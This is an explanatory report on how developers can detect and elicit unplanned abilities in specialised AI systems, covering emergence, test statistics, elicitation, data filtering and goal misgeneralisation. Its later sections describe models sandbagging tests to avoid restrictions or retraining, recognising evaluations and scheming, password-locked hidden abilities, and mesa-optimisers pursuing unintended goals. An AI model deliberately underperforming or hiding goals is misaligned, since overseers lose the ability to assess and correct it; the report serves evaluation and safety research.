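OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to a suite of tests before deployment, but states only that risk assessment "may take place" at other points in a model's life. OpenAI went further after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI describes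 it as something to work towards.

OpenAI's guidelines for safer training apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They include using training checkpoints to attack the company's own containment systems, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

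The companies wrote all of these documents for large general models, so a developer of a specialised system can't adopt them unchanged. Google's check for a change in capability relies partly on general benchmarks, which a genome model can't process. The policies also concern abilities that could cause severe harm, and a chess network could become much more general without getting close to any of them.

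A safety buffer still applies. If a genome model's score on remote tasks has risen by as much as 6 percentage points between tests, and a score of 40% would worry the company, it should set its threshold for investigating at 34% or lower. Otherwise the score could pass 40% before the next test.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A buffer works only if scores rise gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases where scores apparently did not. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

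Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that some of these jumps come from the scoring. A sum with a long answer usually counts as right only if every digit is right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching can hide gradual improvement.

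The genome model's test of new rules shows how this works. The model must write 12 letters, each standing for 0 or 1, and an answer counts only if all 12 are right. If mistakes on different letters are independent, the share of correct answers is the accuracy on a single letter raised to the power of 12:

| Letters right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 6.9% |
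| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

A tester who counts correct letters would see the model improve from the start, while one who counts only whole answers would see almost no improvement until the model gets about 70% of the letters right, and then a steep rise.

Scoring can't explain every jump, though. Nam and colleagues gave partial credit by measuring how closely the network's output matched the right answer, and the curves for individual tasks still rose abruptly, whether they varied training time, the amount of data or the size of the network. A network that has half-learned a parity task still scores at chance, so there is little partial success to measure.

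A practical objection to dismissing jumps as artefacts is that users often need the whole answer. A protein sequence with several wrong amino acids may not work at all, so a jump in complete successes is a real change in what people can do with the model. The developer should keep the all-or-nothing score to track that change and use the partial-credit score as a warning.

More recent work suggests that luck can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning the skill and others failing. The chance of learning the skill rose gradually as the networks got larger, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. The results split this way even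 with scores that give partial credit.

Of 40 identically designed networks, 27 learned the hard parity task described earlier. A developer who trained one such network as a pilot would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no ability at all, and could have concluded that the design was safe to train again. A pilot can give an early warning, but the developer still has to test the run that produces the final system.

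Developers should use scores that give partial credit and test more often when those scores start rising faster. For the genome model, the company could record the share of correct letters or, better, the probability the model gives to each correct letter. It might halve the gap between tests whenever a score rises at least twice as fast as before and by more than chance would explain. It should also go back and test the checkpoints it saved in between. Abilities that work like parity may still emerge without warning, so the company should keep testing often enough to notice them soon after they appear.

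### Comparing two checkpoints

A higher average score does not show what has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure changes in behaviour when someone modifies a model. It was written for the Joint Research Centre to help regulators decide whether a modified model has become a new model under the AI Act. A developer can use the same methods to compare checkpoints.

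One method is to compare capability profiles. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the ability scores, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall. An alternative is to take only the largest change. The theorem prover from earlier, which started with scores of 5 in reasoning and 1 in three other domains, shows a drawback of both:

| Later scores | Sum of changes | Largest change | Average change outside reasoning |
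|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 2 (broader) | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 8, 1, 1, 1 (better at reasoning) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 (worse at reasoning) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The sum is the same in all three cases, and the largest change is smallest in the case that matters. These measures suit a regulator who wants to know whether a model has changed. A developer looking for generality also needs to know the direction of each change and to separate the target domain from the others, as in the last column.

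One useful property of the sum is that, if each ability keeps moving in the same direction, the changes between successive checkpoints add up to the change over the whole period. This matters because slow growth is easy to miss. If a score rises by 0.2 between successive checkpoints, each step may look like noise, but the total after ten steps is 2. Testers should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one as well as with the previous one.

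The other method is to compare answers item by item. Two checkpoints can have identical profiles and still get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer. For questions with m options and models with accuracies p and q, it is:

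expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (m − 1)

Suppose two checkpoints each get 40% of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.16 + 0.36/3 = 0.28. κ is 0.75 if they choose the same option on 82% of the questions, and 0.25 if they do so on only 46%. Accuracy is 40% in both cases, but in the second the network has changed how it answers. The full version of CAPA uses the probability given to every option, so it can detect changes before the chosen answer changes.

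Low agreement is only a reason to look more closely, because a network that switches from always choosing option A to always choosing option B changes every answer without learning anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for regulation because item-level results depend heavily on which questions the tester picks, and regulators care about broad changes. For a specialised system, narrow changes matter too, since a new side capability may affect only a few kinds of item. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either method and leave that choice to policymakers.

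### How many items a test needs

Some of the difference between two checkpoints is luck. If a network gets a share p of items right in the long run, its score on n randomly chosen items typically misses p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A network that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right on average. The standard error of its score is 4.3 percentage points with 100 items and 1.4 with 1,000. Most scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a guessing network will usually score between about 16% and 34% on the shorter test and between about 22% and 28% on the longer one.

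If the network has gained a weak ability, its true success rate might be 30%. Suppose the tester wants guessing to cause a false alarm no more than 1% of the time. With 100 items, the threshold must be at least 36 right answers, which the network will reach only about 12% of the time. With 1,000 items, the threshold is about 283, which the network will reach about 89% of the time. A developer who uses 100 items will usually miss the ability, and may take the low score as evidence that it is absent.

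These figures assume that the items are independent. Software that generates items often produces many versions of the same puzzle, and a network that solves one version is likely to solve the others. If 1,000 items come from 50 templates, 20 from each, and results on the same template have a correlation of 0.2, they give about as much information as 208 independent items. The standard error is then 3 points instead of 1.4. Adding templates reduces it much more than adding versions of the same templates.

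Giving both checkpoints the same items can make a comparison more precise. If the score rises from 250 to 280 out of 1,000, the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 50 went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the net gain of 30 is 3.6 times its standard error (the square root of 70, or about 8.4), which is very unlikely to be luck. If 250 improved and 220 got worse, the same gain is only 1.4 times its standard error.

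An ability may appear in one training run by luck. Testing a checkpoint on a thousand items can show that it has the ability, but the developer needs more runs to learn whether the same design would develop it again.

### Repeated tests and fresh items

Running 40 tests at each of 50 checkpoints produces 2,000 results. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, a system with no new abilities will still produce about 20 false alarms. These will tend to cluster, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and a network that scores well on a set of items by chance will often do so again a week later. Three alarms in a row on the same items are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent alarms would be.

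The tester could make every test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run below 1%, each test would need a false alarm rate of 0.0005%. With 1,000 four-option items, that raises the threshold from about 28% to about 31%. The network with a true success rate of 30% would then have less than a one-in-four chance of reaching the threshold at any one checkpoint.

Retesting on new items misses fewer real abilities. The tester keeps the 1% line for the first test. When a score crosses that line, they create new items of the same kind, from new templates where possible, and test the same checkpoint again. If the new items are independent of the old ones, only 1% of the 20 false alarms should also pass the second test, or 0.2 on average. The network with the weak ability passes both tests about 79% of the time, and it can be tested again at the next checkpoint.

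The second score is also the better estimate of the ability. The first attracted attention because it was high, and some of that was probably luck, so it will tend to be an overestimate.

The developer should fix the score thresholds, the number of items and the confirmation procedure before training starts, and record every test, including those that found nothing. One striking success means little if readers don't know that it came from 2,000 attempts. The thresholds for the partial scores that control how often to test can be less strict, because a false alarm there only leads to an extra test.

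### Signs inside the network

Measurements of the network itself might show that something has changed before anyone has thought of a test for it. The simplest is the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A sudden drop or a bump in its curve can mark a new stage, but the loss is averaged over all the data and can hide changes that affect a small part of it.

Some progress does not show in the loss. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that the weights of networks learning parity tasks moved steadily towards the solution while accuracy was still at chance. Their measurements required knowing the task, so they would be hard to apply to an ability nobody expects.

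The local learning coefficient measures how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without making the network worse, and it does not require a list of abilities. Near a checkpoint, some settings of the weights have a loss within a small amount ε of the checkpoint's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region containing these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if every weight matters in the ordinary way and d/4 if half of them make no difference. A lower λ therefore means that the network's solution is simpler in this particular sense.

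Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. A program repeatedly nudges the weights at random while holding them close to the checkpoint's values, and records the loss each time. The estimate is:

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss after nudging − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples. The answer depends on settings such as the size of the nudges, so the tester has to keep them the same at every checkpoint.

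In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this number in two small networks: a language model and a network that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Training fell into distinct periods in which the estimate rose or fell, and these periods coincided with changes in what the networks did. The language model, for instance, first learned which words often follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text.

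This is evidence that changes in the coefficient coincide with new abilities in small networks, and the researchers call it suggestive. It falls well short of showing that the coefficient can predict a new ability before tests detect it. A developer would also need to know how often the coefficient changes when no new ability appears, and how often an ability appears without any change. Even if the signal were reliable, a developer could not tell from it whether a chess network had learned draughts or just a better way to play endgames.

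Companies are starting to try similar measurements on large models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of Goodfire's main aims there is to monitor training runs. For a specialised system, it makes sense for now to use these measurements to decide when to test further. If the coefficient or the loss changes direction sharply, the developer can run the full suite on the checkpoints just before and after the change, and start an open search for new abilities if the suite finds nothing.

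## Bringing out hidden abilities

A checkpoint can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. The tester may have worded the task badly, the software around the model may discard something the model needs, or earlier training may have taught the model to respond in some other way. A score is therefore only a lower bound on ability. Trying to bring out a hidden ability is called elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

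*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt (the text a user gives the model) would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. One good prompt can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because an untried prompt might reveal it.

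### Ways to raise the score

The easiest method is to change the input, by rewording the request or adding worked examples. Details unrelated to the task can also affect the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Tools can raise the score further. A language model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication may get every answer right once it can use a calculator. The software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, also affects the score because it controls what the model sees at each step and what it can remember. Even a chess network that returns a single move can play better if a program runs it on the positions that might arise over the next few moves, then picks the sequence that leads to the best position.

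Fine-tuning is the most powerful way to bring out hidden abilities because it changes the model's weights. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, since it can teach an ability as well as reveal one.

How far a tester should go depends on what other people will be able to do with the system. If a company keeps the weights private and only lets users type requests, the tester should concentrate on prompts and any tools that come with the product. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so the tester should too.

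### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. With it, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed long conversations to fit within the model's input.

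The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same setting, the gap is between 36 and 81 percentage points. The Standard harness cost more at every setting, so spending too little on the test doesn't explain the low scores.

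OpenAI had found a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

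ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. A developer worried about unplanned abilities should give more weight to the higher score, since users will probably run the model with software that suits it.

Comparisons still need the same harness on both sides. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. A developer who improves the test software halfway through training could similarly mistake the resulting jump in scores for a new ability. Running the new software on an older checkpoint would show how much of the jump came from the software.

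ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. To find out how much the model contributes, a tester can give the same tools to a much weaker model and compare the results.

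### Models with a known hidden ability

A tester who fails to find an ability usually can't tell whether the method failed or the system lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They fine-tuned language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to copy the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers used the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then tried to recover it without the password.

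Fine-tuning on a single good example of a solved problem often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code. Using 512 examples was not much better than using four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also tended to unlock performance on other kinds, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

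The demonstrations had to be good, though. When a mediocre model wrote them, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their real ability. This is a problem if a system is better than its testers at something, because nobody can write a good demonstration for it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, since the tester only has to recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes in code. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it, because there were too few correct answers to reinforce. A specialised system might have the same problem with tasks far from its field. If a genome model never produces a correct answer to a logic puzzle by chance, rewards won't bring out an ability to solve such puzzles.

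The abilities in these experiments may have been unusually easy to recover because fine-tuning hid them only superficially. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, and without the password half of the functions did nothing. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many examples as unlocking networks that were locked after their initial training, but the total was still small.

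#### A blind test

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could find such models without being told which they were. Sandbagging means concealing one's true abilities. One team prepared five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

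The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time it caught the sandbagger it had missed but wrongly cleared the other, and it classified two of the five models correctly.

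Fine-tuning worked better than this result suggests. A single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full hidden ability in both sandbaggers. The team cleared the second sandbagger because it underperformed on only one test, a set of computer security challenges, and there was no time to set up fine-tuning for that test. Fine-tuning on other tests didn't change the model's score on the security challenges. The tester can't count on a demonstration of one task to bring out hidden ability on all the others, as it often did in the earlier experiments, and so should fine-tune on the task in question.

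Harmless models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because their opponent always replied the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen. Even for the second sandbagger, a single demonstration raised the score by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13.

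Such gains are false alarms if the developer wants to know whether the model was hiding something, but they are part of the answer if the developer only wants to know what someone could do with the model after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights, which they thought might disrupt whatever was holding a model back. This method needs no demonstrations, so it would suit a genome model. But at the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it wasn't. The results also varied too much from task to task for the method to be a reliable test.

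The main game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same language model, so these experiments can't show how often such methods work. A developer can estimate how often its own tests miss hidden abilities by planting some in copies of its system.

### Abilities that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes try to make a model worse at something dangerous. They can leave the relevant material out of the training data, which is called filtering, or train the finished model to lose the ability, which is called unlearning. Both can produce the same low test score, but they leave the model in different states.

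In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents on potentially hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The researchers also applied an unlearning method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. They tested all the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

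Filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective at first. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their biology knowledge, while the filtered ones showed no improvement. Since the articles didn't teach that knowledge, the circuit-broken models must have retained it.

The filtered models were also much more resistant to fine-tuning on the missing subject itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo other protections. Their filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

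However, the filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could still understand them, so a tester who asks only closed-book questions could badly underestimate what such a model can do with a search engine.

#### Specialised biology models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biology models. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, the genome model that learned rules from examples. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore the abilities this had removed.

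Fine-tuning partly restored the lost ability, but the evidence is weaker than it may first appear. The fine-tuned model became much better at predicting the material it had just seen. On similar material that the researchers had held back, it was not significantly better than a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria. On a separate prediction task involving an unfamiliar virus, it improved from chance to somewhat better than chance, but a purpose-built tool was much more accurate. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so the study can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

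In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models in matched pairs, one with viral proteins in its training data and one with them filtered out. The pairs came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. An ability counted as recovered when the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered model in its pair.

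Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models because their unfiltered counterparts had learned more from the viral data. Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering language models' training data becomes more effective as training compute grows.

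Fine-tuning on the removed material restored almost all of the lost performance in the two tasks where Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery. This took more computation for larger models, but cost less than $80 even for the largest. Larger models improved more per step but had more lost performance to recover. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain. They also measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

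The filtered models had never seen the viral proteins, so fine-tuning had to teach them a good deal, though it cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the 10,000 steps that O'Brien's filtered models resisted would cost only about $50. A low retraining cost therefore doesn't show that a model already had an ability, and a tester who wants to know has to compare the cost with something else.

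Filtering the training data may also leave a model with more ability than its answers show. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of the biology model Evo 2 to make some virus-related predictions about as well as a model trained without filtering. This didn't require changing Evo 2's weights, but the classifier still has to be trained and could learn part of the task itself. Running the same test on an untrained network would therefore be a useful control.

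### Telling a suppressed ability from an absent one

If an ability is already in the weights, the model should need much less training to show it than a similar model that never had it. Michaud and colleagues reasoned the same way about their pruned networks.

Take the hospital's summariser, which now fails at writing code. Suppose the general model it came from solves 45% of a set of coding problems. The tester fine-tunes separate copies of the summariser on different numbers of solved problems, and does the same with a model of similar size that has never seen code. These results are invented:

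| Solved problems used for fine-tuning | Hospital's summariser | Model that never saw code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 0% |
| 100 | 43% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 55% | 40% |

One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the jump to 38% shows that the summariser already could. The result at 20,000 problems doesn't show this, because the other model learned to write code from the same data. By then the summariser has also overtaken the model it came from, so some of its ability is new. If the tester had tried only 20,000 problems, they couldn't have separated the ability the summariser had retained from what it had just learned.

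A suitable comparison model may not exist. Almost all large language models have been trained on code, for instance, so a tester who needs one that hasn't may have to train a smaller model. For a network trained from scratch, an early checkpoint or an untrained copy will do, as in the tests of learning speed.

The filtered model and its unfiltered twin should go through exactly the same fine-tuning, because an improvement in the filtered model could otherwise be mistaken for a hidden ability coming back. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted data alone recovered some of the filtered model's performance on viral proteins, but it also improved the unfiltered twin, and a clear gap remained between them.

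A tester can check for knowledge of facts more directly by fine-tuning the summariser on questions about 50 medicines, then asking about 50 others. The dose of one medicine rarely reveals the dose of another, so if the model answers correctly, it must have known the facts before the fine-tuning. This works less well for skills, because a model can learn a general rule from a few examples and apply it to new ones.

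A model can also learn test-taking shortcuts during fine-tuning without learning any biology. For example, on the multiple-choice benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and used a version of the test that doesn't show the model the options.

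Some cases will remain unclear. A model that knows one programming language well may need only a few hundred examples to learn another it has never seen. Its ability to use the second language was neither hidden nor entirely absent, since it already had most of what it needed. It makes sense to record how much training the model needed instead of forcing the result into one category. The amount also shows how close the system is to having the ability.

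### Underperforming on purpose

A sufficiently capable model might deliberately give poor answers on a test, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. To do this, it would need to tell tests from ordinary use, have a goal that a low score serves, and make its mistakes believable.

General language models already have some of these abilities. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved differently, adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker system, and schemed in scenarios designed to encourage it. They add that current models would probably struggle to get past even basic monitoring. People trained the sandbagging models in their own study to underperform, so those models don't show that models choose to do so.

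Looking inside the model may help, but it isn't yet reliable. In the blind test, a detector trained to recognise dishonesty from the model's internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger. It also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust it enough to act on it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) surveys recent research and notes that such detectors work differently from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on.

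Deliberate underperformance is much less likely in a chess network. A board position doesn't show whether the game is part of a test, and the network's training gave it no information about evaluations or what happens after them. The same is true of a model trained only on genomes. For these systems, badly encoded tasks are a much bigger concern.

A network can do worse under certain conditions without having learned anything about tests, though. The small networks that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from the start had learned only their functions and the password. Something similar could happen by accident if every sequence in a genome model's training data began with a species label. The model might then do badly whenever a tester left the label out. The tester should therefore find out exactly how the training data was laid out and try the same layout in the tests.

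The hospital's summariser differs because it comes from a model that was probably trained on a lot of text about AI testing. Taylor and colleagues also warn that careless unlearning can unintentionally make a model underperform. The hospital can make its test requests look like ordinary work and fine-tune a copy of the model on a correct demonstration of each important task. Both precautions take little effort, but fine-tuning has worked mainly on models that people deliberately locked. A model that underperformed because of its own goals might be harder to unlock.

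## Looking for planning and internal objectives

Tests of ability don't show whether a system has goals, such as one that would give it a reason to score low, so a developer needs other methods to look for goals.

The worry that an AI system might develop its own goals usually combines three claims: that the system plans ahead, that it represents a goal, and that this goal differs from the one its developers trained it on. Each claim needs different evidence. (Activations, in the table, are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.)

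| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It plans ahead | Its activations contain its future steps, and changing them changes what it does | It performs well at a game that people play by planning |
| It represents a goal | Changing one part of its activations makes it head competently for a different outcome | Its behaviour looks purposeful |
| Its goal differs from the training goal | It competently does something else when the two goals conflict | It fails at its task in a new situation |

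A chess network might plan several moves ahead to win, as its developers intended. A system can also pursue the wrong outcome through learned habits, without planning.

### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the concern its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system fits this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching.

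Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. It often produces a network that follows learned rules of thumb, but it could also produce one that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective would be whatever happened to produce good results in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to search for doors or for red things, and the developers couldn't tell which from its behaviour until it met a blue door.

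Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a search at all. Training has a limited amount of optimisation to spend, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. The system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different strategy. Training can tune the system's responses directly, which spreads the effort across all N. Or it can spend f(x) on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation. The total in each situation is:

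(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 bits and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With 5 kinds of situation, direct tuning gives 20 bits in each, while putting everything into search gives 10 in each. With 50 kinds, direct tuning gives 2 bits in each, while search still gives 10.

If the model is right, systems with restricted tasks are less likely to become optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues propose restricting tasks as a precaution. However, a specialised task can still be very varied. They thought a network might have to learn something like a search to play chess well, because chess has so many positions. Even a single long maze could favour search, because a short procedure for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of every turn. They also expect systems that model people to be more likely to become optimisers, since people make plans and pursue goals. A network trained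 on weather maps doesn't have to model plans or goals, so it lacks this pressure to become an optimiser.

This was a theoretical argument, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as a toy with many questionable assumptions. They also point out that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one.

### Separating goals that coincide in training

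To separate two goals that coincided in training, a tester has to create situations in which they conflict.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

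During training, the agent earned as much reward by running right as it would have by seeking the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. A small share of unusual examples can therefore determine which goal a system appears to learn, so developers should record what their training data contains.

When the agent missed the coin, it might have been heading for the wall or just running right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, and kept running right. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the agent and its critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

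The same study includes cases where the right answer is less obvious. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so a tester can only call this a mistake after deciding which of the two the agent was supposed to pursue.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show the agents were optimisers. An agent that only pressed "right" and jumped over obstacles would also have run past the coin.

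Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition that works for any system that learns. Goal misgeneralisation occurs in a new situation if:

- the system has the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition requires the tester to check that the system could have done the right thing, but it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well takes little training compared with learning the task from scratch. This is much the same as the test for telling a suppressed ability from an absent one.

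One of their examples shows why the check matters. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the guide even though its inputs showed that it was losing points.

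Short tests can hide this kind of problem. In another game, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps did well at that length, because monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved correctly. Developers should run some tests for much longer than the system ever ran in training.

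Language models can fail in the same way without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it often asked for the value of 6.

A tester can check whether the chess network aims at capturing pieces instead of winning by giving it positions in which the only winning move gives up the queen. If the network plays something else, it may value keeping its queen over winning, or it may not have found the win. The tester can fine-tune a copy on a few such sacrifices and measure how quickly it learns to play others. If it needs far fewer examples than an untrained network, it probably had most of the ability already.

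### A measure of goal-directedness

Testers can also measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for this purpose. MEG compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes the system chooses at random, and the other assumes it pursues a particular goal with some degree of competence.

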